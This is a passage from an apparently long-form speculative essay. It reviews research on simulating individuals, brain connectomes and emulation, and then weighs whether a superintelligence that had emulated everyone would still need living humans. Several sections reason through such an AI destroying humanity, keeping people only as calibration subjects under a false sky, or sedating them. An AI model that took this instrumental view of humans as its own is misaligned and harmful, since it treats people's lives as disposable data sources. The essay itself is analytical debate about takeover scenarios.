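The best-known attempt to simulate particular people is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered a long social survey, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the questions again, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

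The original result, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports it, was that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people did. Park and colleagues have since repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. This is how often each method matched a participant's first answer in the survey:

| Method | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 35% |
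| Always giving the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts, such as age and politics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation without extra training was about 92% as accurate as the participants themselves, but always giving the most common answer would score 75% on that scale without simulating anyone. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency a simulation closes. The simulation without extra training closed about two thirds of that gap, and the specially trained model closed almost four fifths.

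When the researchers removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This suggests that a few facts about someone are enough to predict many of their ordinary opinions. The rest of the interview may still contain useful information, since a survey asks about only a small part of anyone's life.

The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average error in the economic games was 0.29 with the full information, slightly worse than the 0.28 from assuming that everyone makes the average choice. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people were too rational, and adding information about the real people didn't correct this. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, typically about fivefold.

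Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found larger problems when they asked new questions. They built digital twins of real people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, on topics from luxury shopping to sharing misinformation, and compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes. They calculated accuracy by dividing the difference between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. For example, if the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.833.

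The twins scored 0.748 on average, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person. Given only fourteen demographic facts, the model scored 0.746, which was not significantly worse than the full twin. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. The twins also misjudged the average answer. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' estimates of averages were about as accurate as those from asking ten people.

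Park and colleagues checked whether their newer simulations had the same fault. Simulations given only demographic facts agreed with a generic simulated person 75% of the time and with the real participant 61% of the time. Those given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic person 64% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time. The newer simulations therefore capture something about individuals. The two projects also used different questions, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the interviews. Peng and colleagues suspect that well-known surveys are easier because language models may have seen them in training.

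Marcel Binz and colleagues built Centaur (2025) by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices, made by about 60,000 people in 160 kinds of psychology experiment. It predicted people's choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that this approach leads to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that a system which thinks and one which doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching people's choices can't show that Centaur works as people do.

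The objection matters less if an AI only wants to know which of two gambles people prefer, because it could use Centaur without caring how it works. An AI studying how evolved minds make decisions would learn much less from Centaur. A model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons is also likely to fail in situations unlike its training data, and those are probably the situations a superintelligence would most want to ask about.

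Even small models are now fairly good at answering questions about groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a simulation that can run on a laptop. It correctly predicted which way groups differed in opinion surveys in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics.

### Scanning a brain

A brain scan can record things that a person never expresses in words or behaviour. Neuroscientists call a complete map of the connections between neurons a connectome. They usually make one as follows:

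1. They treat the dead brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place.
2. They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.)
3. An electron microscope photographs each section in enough detail to show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
4. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section.
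5. People correct the software where it has joined two neurons together or split one apart.

Another method, expansion microscopy, enlarges the tissue by filling it with a gel that swells in water and pulls everything apart evenly. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 300 nanometres. If the tissue swells to 15 times its original width, details that were 20 nanometres apart end up 300 apart, and the microscope can distinguish them. It can also show coloured labels attached to particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't. Some researchers give each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, which helps software match up fragments of the same neuron.

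Both methods destroy the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and electrodes on the scalp leave it intact, but they can't pick out single neurons.

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete connectome. FlyWire, an online project in which scientists and volunteers corrected software's tracing of neurons, published the brain of a female fly in 2024, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In September 2026 a British and American team published a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that controls its legs. It has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. According to the WebWire press release *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly imaged the surface of each piece and shaved off a thin layer. This took seven electron microscopes a year. About 95% of the cells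 in the brain are common to both sexes.

Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. They first recorded how the living mouse's neurons responded to videos. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) describes teams working 12-hour shifts for 12 days to cut and image the tissue. Software and people then spent months tracing more than 524 million synapses among over 200,000 cells. A similar map of human tissue also covers about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. By 2025 researchers had fully corrected the tracings of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

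The images of the mouse sample take up 1.6 petabytes, or 1.6 million gigabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would need about a billion gigabytes, and a human brain 2 to 2.8 trillion. The best compression so far shrinks such data by a factor of up to 128, which would leave about 16 to 22 billion gigabytes for a human brain.

A list of connections would be far smaller than the images. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. For each one, the list would have to identify two of the 86 billion neurons, which takes 37 bits each, and might use six more bits for the strength of the connection. That makes 10 bytes per synapse and about a million gigabytes in total, about two million times less than the uncompressed images. But an AI could throw away the images only if it was sure it would never need anything else in them.

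### Why a wiring diagram is not a working brain

A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but not what happens when one fires. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the effect of a synapse depends on the types and arrangement of its proteins, on the shape and excitability of the receiving neuron, and on chemicals that change the state of the whole brain. In an ordinary electron microscope image, a synapse that transmits signals can look the same as a silent one.

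Researchers could try to work out the missing connection strengths by recording a living brain, but different strengths can produce the same activity. Suppose a neuron gets signals from two others that always fire together, and their combined effect is 10. Each connection could have a strength of 5, or one could have 9 and the other 1. The recording would be the same in both cases, but the neuron would respond differently if only one of the other two fired. To determine the strengths, researchers have to intervene by activating those two neurons separately.

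Nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*. In mice, the most recorded at once is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, and the method is too slow to catch every signal.

A dispute over a virtual fly shows how hard it is to judge whether an emulation works. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walks to food, stops to clean itself and eats. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the team combined published models of a fly's brain, visual system and body. The team chose by hand how a few of the brain's output neurons would control the body. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

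Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with a "digital sphinx". Her team connected a worm's wiring diagram to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to translate between them. The fly could walk, even though the worm has only about 300 neurons and no legs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network might have produced a walking fly if attached the same way. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

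In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tested the wiring more strictly. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord without any training, and used two fixed rules to connect the network to a virtual body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of mazes. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which but kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when they replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off. This is good evidence that the wiring contains much of what a fly needs to follow a smell.

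The failures are just as informative. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and only seven worked as they should:

- The neuron that triggers an emergency take-off could not activate the muscle neuron it controls. In a real fly an electrical connection does this, and the wiring diagram doesn't include it. The pathway worked after the researchers added one by hand.
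- A smell activated 68% of the neurons in one part of the brain, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. To correct this, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one type of synapse to 15% of its original value.
- Two cells that calm this region in a real fly excited it in the model, because software had misjudged from the images which chemical they release.

The model could also learn to avoid a smell, but only because the researchers supplied a rule for how dopamine weakens certain synapses. A wiring diagram records the result of past learning but not the rules for how the brain will change next. An emulation without those rules would be of little use for studying how a person develops.

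Simulations of larger brains already exist, but they are not copies of any individual's brain. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a model of the mouse cortex for virtual experiments, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. *CerebroSim* (2026) presents a simulator that can handle 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has. These projects show that computers are nearly big enough to simulate a human brain, but no one has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse or human brain to run on them.

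Forecasts for the next steps are cautiously optimistic. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse model of the whole mouse brain as feasible within five years, and one based on a primate's wiring as feasible in about ten. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) says scientists could recreate the brain function of a small animal in the next several years, and that human brain emulation might happen in our lifetime. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful.

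### Simulated societies

Nobody has emulated even one person, so today's simulated societies use language models to play people. *Generative Agents* (2023) placed such characters in a virtual town called Smallville, where they remembered their experiences, planned their days, passed on news and formed relationships. A hundred people compared how believable the characters' interview answers were with answers from other versions of the software and from a human writer. The comparison did not test whether a real town would behave the same way.

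Newer simulations are much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions a society of more than 10,000 agents for studying universal basic income, and others for studying vaccine hesitancy and job fairs. *S²-MAS* (2026) includes 500 million personas, each described by 36 facts about a household and calibrated to real survey data. If each fact could take ten values, a persona would contain about 120 bits, as much as a computer uses to store 15 letters.

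Adding more personas does not correct errors about individuals, and small errors can change what a society does. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people. One will start a riot alone, another will join when one person is rioting, another when two are, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, only the first person riots. An opinion survey would hardly distinguish the two crowds.

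Current simulations don't come close to that precision. In Park and colleagues' survey, simulated answers had 70% of the spread of real ones when based on demographic facts, and 87% when based on interviews and surveys. A simulated society may therefore lack the unusual people who start riots, religions and companies. The simulation is also hard to test, because a real society doesn't go through the same events twice. A developer could check it against past events, but their outcomes may already be in the language model's training data.

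### Which gaps a superintelligence could close

Much of the remaining work looks like engineering. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to image a whole mouse brain. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger, so imaging one at the same speed would take about 300,000 microscope-years, which is more than any human laboratory could manage. A superintelligence that could build 300,000 microscopes would finish in about a year, and it would presumably also invent faster ones.

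In the mouse estimate, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. E11 Bio (2024), which is developing the barcode method, argues that this bottleneck must shrink massively before anyone can map whole mammalian brains. AI can take over this kind of work. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software cuts the most important kinds of error by about 90% or more. This brings the cost of proofreading a cubic-millimetre sample down to about the cost of imaging it. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, expect AI to drive much of the further progress in mapping brains.

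Computing power would not be a serious obstacle either. A simple model of a mouse brain needs one to two terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven of today's largest AI chips. If each human neuron needed as much memory as a mouse neuron, a human brain would take about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, a small part of a large data centre. Moving signals between the chips quickly enough would be harder.

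Working out how a brain functions from its structure is harder, but enough experiments may make it possible. Kording and colleagues propose measuring how samples of living tissue respond to stimulation, then scanning the same samples with their proteins labelled. Software could learn from these pairs to predict a synapse's behaviour from its appearance, even in brains that nobody had ever recorded. The paired data don't yet exist, and useful software would probably need examples from hundreds of types of synapse in different conditions. A superintelligence could run many such experiments at once, but it could not make the tissue respond or learn any faster.

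Experts disagree about how much detail an emulation needs. Some think it will be enough to record neurons, their connections and a few kinds of molecule. Others think an emulation may have to include individual molecules and even their shapes. The difference matters because recording ten times as finely in all three dimensions produces a thousand times as much data. If very fine detail matters, fixing and slicing the brain might also disturb what the AI needs to record.

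Light scatters in brain tissue, and stronger light heats and damages it. Zanichelli and colleagues think this may limit how many neurons anyone can record at once in a living brain. A superintelligence might therefore never be able to watch every neuron in a living person. It might not need to if it could learn how neurons behave from samples and then scan the whole brain after death. But a scan would not show the brain's exact chemical state at that moment, so an emulation would have to start from an estimate of it.

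Greater intelligence also can't recover information that no longer exists. Altman estimates that humanity produces about 100 trillion words a day, or roughly 12,500 per person. At that rate, a person would produce about 270 million words in 60 years. Even at a generous ten bits per word, a complete transcript would take up about a third of a gigabyte, a three-millionth of the space needed to list the brain's connections. An AI could fill in some of the rest from its general knowledge of people, but many different brains could have produced the same words. For people who died without leaving a preserved brain, most of what they never expressed is probably lost for good.

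But a substitute doesn't have to be perfect. When people are asked the same survey questions two weeks later, they repeat only about four fifths of their answers, so an AI could not reasonably expect a simulation to match them more closely than that. If it wanted to know how opinions vary across a population, a good behavioural model might be enough. To learn how a person would change over decades in an unfamiliar world, it would probably need an emulation, and some philosophers doubt that even a perfect copy would be enough.

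Because scanning destroys the brain, the AI would also need to test its method before it scanned everyone. It could record a few living people, scan them, and check whether their emulations behaved as they had. Until the emulations passed this test, living people would still be useful to it.

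## Arguments that no record can replace living people

A superintelligence might eventually build accurate emulations of everyone alive. Some people argue that it would still need living humans, however good its microscopes and computers became. If they are right, living people would always supply knowledge that the AI could not get using fewer resources, even after it had scanned everyone.

### Too complex to copy

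The most ambitious of these arguments comes from Tom Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?*. Dekan assumes that a superintelligence will have achieved most of its practical aims, so its main remaining aim might be to learn as much as possible. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. Any model of humanity leaves something out, as a map leaves out most of the city it shows.
2. There may be no way to describe a person fully using less information than the person contains.
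3. There may be no way to predict a society except by following everything that happens in it.
4. An AI that destroyed humanity would therefore lose knowledge it could not get anywhere else.

His starting assumption excludes the titanium-cube maker, which can always make another cube. But the argument is worth testing on an AI that wants knowledge above all else.

Step 2 relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information something contains:

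K(*x*) = length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*

A million ones in a row have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, although they look random. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. There are far fewer short programs than long sequences, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

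Human lives are much less random than coin tosses, since people share most of their genes and many of their habits. Even if Dekan is right that no program can shorten the description of a person, the AI could still make the long record it would need. Computers copy incompressible files as easily as other files of the same length.

Dekan's argument is stronger if a full description has to include every atom. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and storing the position of each might take more matter than the body itself, so the only complete map of a person may be the person. But an AI that kept the person alive would still learn only what it observed and stored, which would be another incomplete record. Most of the missing detail also doesn't affect what anyone thinks or does, because people constantly replace their atoms and remain the same people.

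### Processes with no shortcut

Step 3 uses the idea of computational irreducibility, from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if no calculation can reach its outcome in fewer steps than the process takes. Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. In one of them, rule 110, every cell is either 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour, or if both are 1 and its left-hand neighbour is 0. Otherwise it becomes 0. This rule can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it.

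Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science* that he suspects human trains of thought are often irreducible too. He may well be right, but an irreducible process can still be computed step by step, as anyone with enough paper could do to find the thousandth row of rule 110. Wolfram (1985) writes in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that there are two ways to discover what an irreducible system does, "direct simulation or observation". Irreducibility prevents an AI from skipping steps, but the steps don't have to happen in a living brain. A computer might even run them faster. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would simulate a century of thought in about five weeks.

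This leaves Dekan with a better argument than the one he makes. Living people may be the most energy-efficient means of working out what people will do. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If an emulation needed 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest AI chips, at roughly a kilowatt each, it would use at least 45,000 times as much power. An AI with hardware like ours would therefore have a good reason to observe living people instead of emulating them. But a superintelligence would presumably design much more efficient hardware, which would weaken that reason.

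An AI could also avoid most of the steps by asking less detailed questions. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for simpler rules to predict the large-scale behaviour of cellular automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, threw away some of the information about each block, and checked whether another rule correctly predicted the rest. This worked for 240 of the 256 simplest automata.

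One of their examples is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. They divided its row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether all three cells in each block were 1. A much simpler rule predicts how these solid blocks disappear. A stretch of solid blocks loses one block from each end every three steps, so a stretch of 30, surrounded by zeros, is gone after 45 steps. Anyone can work this out in their head, although predicting the exact pattern of cells might require computing every step.

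The method does not always give interesting answers. For rule 110, the only one of the 256 known to be irreducible, Israeli and Goldenfeld's simplest prediction was that a certain arrangement of five cells never appears after the start. They also failed to simplify 12 of the rules that produce random-looking patterns. Nobody has shown that human societies are more like rule 146 than like these 12, though insurers and election forecasters make useful predictions about large groups without following each person.

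Dekan accepts that a rough model would be good enough for routine purposes, such as simulating the world economy. But he argues that complex systems often depend on rare events, and that a small invention or cultural change could make the model's predictions wrong. This is a weakness of statistical models, as Granovetter's rioting crowd shows. However, an AI would need to predict a particular invention only if the invention could affect its plans, and if humans were extinct, they could not do anything it had failed to predict.

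### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Suppose each collision on a billiard table multiplies any error in a ball's position by ten. An AI that knows the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre will be wrong by a metre after six collisions. If it measures a thousand times more precisely, its error will reach a metre only three collisions later.

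Dekan takes one example from a story by Iain M. Banks, in which a superintelligent ship can't predict a snooker ball's path beyond six collisions. He also cites the physicist Michael Berry, who calculated that predicting the ninth collision would require allowing for the gravity of someone standing beside the table, and that by the 56th even an electron ten billion light years away would matter.

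No amount of intelligence can remove the limit that chaos places on prediction, so a superintelligence probably could not forecast human history in detail. But chaos makes only some things hard to predict. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about 10²⁵ air molecules, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions, although the room's temperature and pressure are still easy to predict.

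The AI could also learn what usually happens from many simulated histories. If it wanted to know how often industrial societies destroy themselves within a century, 1,000 accurate simulations would give an answer to within about three percentage points. Each simulated society would soon differ from the real one, but so would a second real society that began almost identically. Keeping the real Earth and waiting a hundred years would give the AI one more result.

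Only living people can supply the history that actually happens next. An AI that wanted to know that history for its own sake would have to let it happen. This wish is much more specific than Dekan's desire to learn as much as possible, and complexity does not explain why an AI would have it.

### The digits of pi

One of Dekan's readers replied that the same argument would require an AI to build larger and larger computers to calculate pi, because the digits never end and the only way to learn more of them is to compute them. An AI that loved knowledge would therefore have to take humans apart and use their atoms to find more digits. The reader argued that Dekan's argument proves too much, because it gives no reason to study one endless subject before another.

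Dekan answered that an AI has to value increasingly complex subjects to become superintelligent, and that humanity is more complex than pi. That comparison is certainly true by Kolmogorov's measure, but by the same measure random static is more complex than humanity, so an AI that valued this kind of complexity would prefer a library of static to a library of human history. Dekan presumably means a richer kind of complexity, with patterns as well as surprises, but he would need to define it and explain why an AI couldn't build something that had more of it.

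Another reader thought, much as Musk's critics do, that humanity, like rocks and stars, was not designed to be interesting, so a superintelligence could create something better for almost any purpose that doesn't refer to humanity or the past. Dekan also suggests that the AI might hesitate to simulate people because ending the simulation would kill them. But an AI that objected to that would presumably object to killing the original people too.

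### Asking new questions

A more practical limitation of records is that nobody can run new experiments on them. The argument from experiment is that an AI will want to know what people do in situations no one has recorded, and that only living people can show it. Whether this is true depends on the kind of question the AI wants to answer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes questions about what happens, what happens if someone intervenes, and what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose an AI is using records of 100 towns to work out whether local newspapers make people more likely to vote. Turnout is 70% in the 50 towns where most adults went to university and 50% in the other 50, whether or not a town has a newspaper. If 40 towns in the first group have newspapers but only ten in the second do, average turnout is 66% in towns with a newspaper and 54% in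 towns without one, even though newspapers have no effect.

If the records include education, the AI can separate its effects from those of newspapers by comparing similarly educated towns. If they don't, the AI could be misled however many towns it studied. It could solve this problem with an experiment, giving newspapers to towns chosen by coin toss so that education would on average be the same in towns with and without newspapers. A dead civilisation can't take part in an experiment, though its records may contain accidental ones, such as a newspaper that closed because its building burned down.

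Questions about what would have happened under different conditions are harder still to answer, even with living people to study. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients recover after taking a drug and the rest die, and the same happens among 1,000 similar patients who don't take it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have died and kill everyone who would have recovered. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. With accurate emulations, the AI could run each patient's emulation twice from the same starting point, once with the drug and once without, and compare the results.

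| | What happened? | What happens if the AI intervenes? | What would this person have done otherwise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Yes, if someone recorded it | Only with assumptions about causes | Only with stronger assumptions |
| Models that imitate behaviour | Sometimes | A guess, least reliable in new situations | A guess |
| Accurate emulations | Only what the person remembers | Yes | Yes |
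| Living people | From now on | Yes | Never directly |

The argument from experiment therefore holds for an AI that has only texts and videos, but not for one with accurate emulations, which would be better experimental subjects than living people for some purposes. The argument also gives people a reason to worry about how they would live, since the AI would be keeping them alive to experiment on them.

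### Checking the copy against the original

All this assumes that the emulations are accurate, which the AI would have to check. A commenter on Dekan's essay argued that even if an AI could simulate humans, it would need the originals to verify the simulations. But the commenter also thought the AI would no longer need real humans once it had calibrated its simulations against them. It might then switch off the simulations too, after collecting the data it wanted.

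To check its emulations against living people, the AI would need a large group, but only a small part of the world's eight billion people. If it compared 3,000 randomly chosen people with their emulations and found no serious mismatch, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than one person in a thousand would produce one. With the same result from three million people, it could be equally confident that the rate was below one in a million. The number of people needed doesn't grow with the number of emulations the AI wants to run.

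The tests would also take time, because even a superintelligence can't make a person live faster. Checking how well an emulation predicts someone's next 50 years would take 50 years. If the AI wanted to know how people adapt to conditions that last many generations, it might have to wait centuries.

Testing a simulation of a society takes more people because societies are chaotic. Even a perfect simulation would diverge from the real society, so the AI would have to compare how often events happen in many simulated societies and many real ones. Suppose half of the small societies in the simulations split into hostile groups within a century. To measure the true rate to within about ten percentage points, the AI would need around 100 separate real societies, or a million people if each has 10,000 members. To measure it to within one percentage point, it would need nearly 10,000 societies,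 or almost 100 million people. This is probably the best scientific reason to keep a large population for a long time.

But the people kept alive might not live in a world anyone would choose. The commenter who raised the need for verification also imagined physical simulations, with thousands of real planets where real people live ordinary lives under a false sky, as in *The Truman Show*. These simulations would be an excellent way to check a model of society.

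An AI could also check its model of humans in ways that use fewer resources. It could build a model from records up to 1990 and test it on records from the next 30 years, provided it kept those later records out of the model. It could store embryos and raise new people whenever it had a question, although they would not have grown up in the old culture. If it was studying humans to learn about aliens, a model that predicted humans perfectly could still be wrong about aliens, so it would eventually have to compare its predictions with actual aliens.

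An AI no longer needs to check its model of humanity once any remaining errors are too small or too unlikely to affect what it does. Dekan may be right to doubt that anyone could ever calibrate such a model perfectly, but for most purposes an AI would not need perfection.

### If emulations are not conscious

An emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for consciousness. He thought a simulated brain would feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, leads to a similar conclusion. According to this theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This depends on the physical circuit, not the software, so an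 ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even while emulating a human brain.

If either view is right, an AI might keep living people for the following reasons:

1. It wants to understand consciousness.
2. Emulations on ordinary computers are not conscious.
3. Only conscious subjects can teach it what it wants to know.

Many philosophers reject the second claim. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a mind work together, whatever they are made of. David Chalmers supports a similar view with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace someone's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person talks and behaves as before at every stage. If consciousness disappeared along the way, the person would never notice, which seems hard to believe. Integrated information theory is also controversial, and in 2023 more than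 a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience.

The third claim seems weaker than the second. Meteorologists learn a great deal about storms from simulations that contain no real rain. An accurate emulation would describe its pains and its favourite music in the same words as the original person, and the AI could trace every step in the emulated brain that led to those words. If integrated information theory is true, the AI could in principle calculate how conscious the original brain had been from a sufficiently detailed scan. It would need a living brain only to learn something that appears in neither structure nor behaviour, such as what it is like to taste coffee. Watching someone drink coffee would not teach it that, so it might have to connect itself to the drinker's brain.

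Suppose all three claims are true anyway. The AI would have a lasting reason to keep some conscious brains. They would not all have to be human, though humans have the advantage that they can describe their experiences. The people it kept would not need jobs, families or a society, and the AI might want many of them asleep or under anaesthetic for comparison. The AI might not need brains at all. Searle accepted that an artificial machine could be conscious if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and integrated information theory allows for conscious machines with the right physical connections. An AI that understood either theory well enough could try to build such a machine.

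### The smallpox stocks

Scientists have argued for more than thirty years about whether a record of the variola virus, which causes smallpox, can replace the live virus. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977. Governments then moved all declared stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

The plan was to sequence the smallpox virus and then destroy the remaining stocks. Joklik recalls in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed* that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended sequencing several strains, and that some scientists and officials called the stocks superfluous once this was done. Robert Massung of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) told BioWorld that his group sequenced the virus because it was due to be destroyed. In 1993 they published all 186,102 letters of the genome of a deadly strain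 from Bangladesh, which take up less than 50 kilobytes at two bits per letter.

A ten-member WHO committee voted unanimously the following year to destroy the smallpox virus. According to Kreeger's *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*, its members thought the risk of an outbreak or a biological attack outweighed the benefits of research, especially since researchers had alternatives to the live virus. Bernard Fields of Harvard Medical School objected that they were destroying "an extremely precious resource". WHO's member states scheduled the destruction for 1999 and then postponed it.

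By 2010 researchers had sequenced nearly 50 strains of smallpox, but *Killing a Killer* (McFadden, 2010) still listed basic unanswered questions, including why the virus was so lethal and why it infected only humans. McFadden thought researchers could learn much more about the immune system from the genome, but considered it an open question whether they would need the live virus to do so.

Other experts thought researchers clearly did not need the live virus. Gareth Williams, a doctor who has written about smallpox, called the intact virus "pretty redundant as a research tool" in The Scientist's *Time to Destroy Remaining Smallpox Virus?* The immunologist Gregory Poland told Smithsonian Magazine in *Should We Destroy Our Last Living Samples of the Virus* that researchers could test vaccines and drugs on related viruses instead. On the other side, *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* repeats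 the argument from verification, warning that a virus rebuilt from its sequence may not behave exactly like the original and that few studies have checked. *Are We There Yet?* (Damon, Damaso and McFadden, 2014) also argued for more research with live virus, but acknowledged that most members of the latest expert reviews now leaned towards stopping.

WHO's advisers eventually considered each use of live smallpox virus separately. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of them thought that developing safer vaccines did not require live virus. They disagreed about diagnostic tests, and most thought that work on antiviral drugs still required live virus. This seems more sensible than asking whether a record can replace the original in general, and an AI could also consider each use of living humans separately.

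The virus still exists. In 2024, WHO's member states endorsed keeping it, and they plan another review by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's *Progress reports* describe a recommendation to use as little live virus as possible in work on diagnostic tests. WHO inspectors visited the American stock in April and May 2026.

This history gives some support to the argument from study. A virus is about the easiest thing to replace with a record, yet 33 years after the first full sequence, careful people still want the original. A human genome leaves out nearly everything its owner has learned. Even a list of the brain's connections, which would be about 20 billion times longer than the virus's genome, would still be an incomplete record of the person.

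The comparison is less comforting in other ways. Keeping the virus in freezers costs very little, and officials have kept it partly because they fear that somebody else has a secret stock. Its main use is to protect living people from smallpox, so research on it still affects decisions that matter to its keepers. Destroying it would also be less final than it sounds, because researchers published the complete synthesis of horsepox, a related virus, in 2018, and WHO accepts that someone could re-create the smallpox virus from public information. People also had a real scientific interest in smallpox, but they wiped out the virus everywhere else and satisfied that interest with a few vials.

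In 2014, officials found 16 forgotten vials in an American government building, six of which contained live virus. Scientists discovered a previously unknown strain when they sequenced the samples, and then destroyed them all.

### Photographs and type specimens

Zoologists have had a similar dispute over whether photographs can replace specimens. When they name a new species, they normally choose one individual, the type specimen, and keep it in a museum. Anyone who later doubts what the name refers to can examine it. The rules allow zoologists to name a species from an illustration, and some have argued that good photographs should be enough. In 2016, 493 researchers argued in a joint reply that a specimen has many features that photographs don't show, and that other scientists need it to check the original description.

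The international commission that sets the rules allows zoologists to name a species without preserving a specimen, but they should have a special reason, such as concern for a rare animal, according to SCNAT's *‘typeless species’*. Krell and Marshall (2017), in *New Species Described From Photographs*, predict that such cases will remain rare. The preference for specimens is strong. When researchers in Croatia tried to name a grasshopper photographed in Peru in 2008, one journal after another rejected their description, according to Mongabay's *Prospect of existence nameless grasshopper sparks taxonomic debate* (2022).

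An owl from Oman shows why the specimen can matter. In 2013 ornithologists described it as a new species from photographs and recordings of its call, because it seemed too rare to capture. Two years later other researchers examined a known species' type specimen, held in a museum since the nineteenth century, and analysed its DNA. They concluded that the Omani owl probably belonged to that species. The people who collected the specimen could not have known that it contained DNA or planned for anyone to analyse it.

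An AI might preserve people for the same reason, to answer questions it had not yet thought of. A brain scan would record far more than a photograph but would still leave out whatever the AI had not known how to measure. But the zoologists' rule also exists partly so that scientists can check each other's work, and a single superintelligence might trust its own records without such checks.

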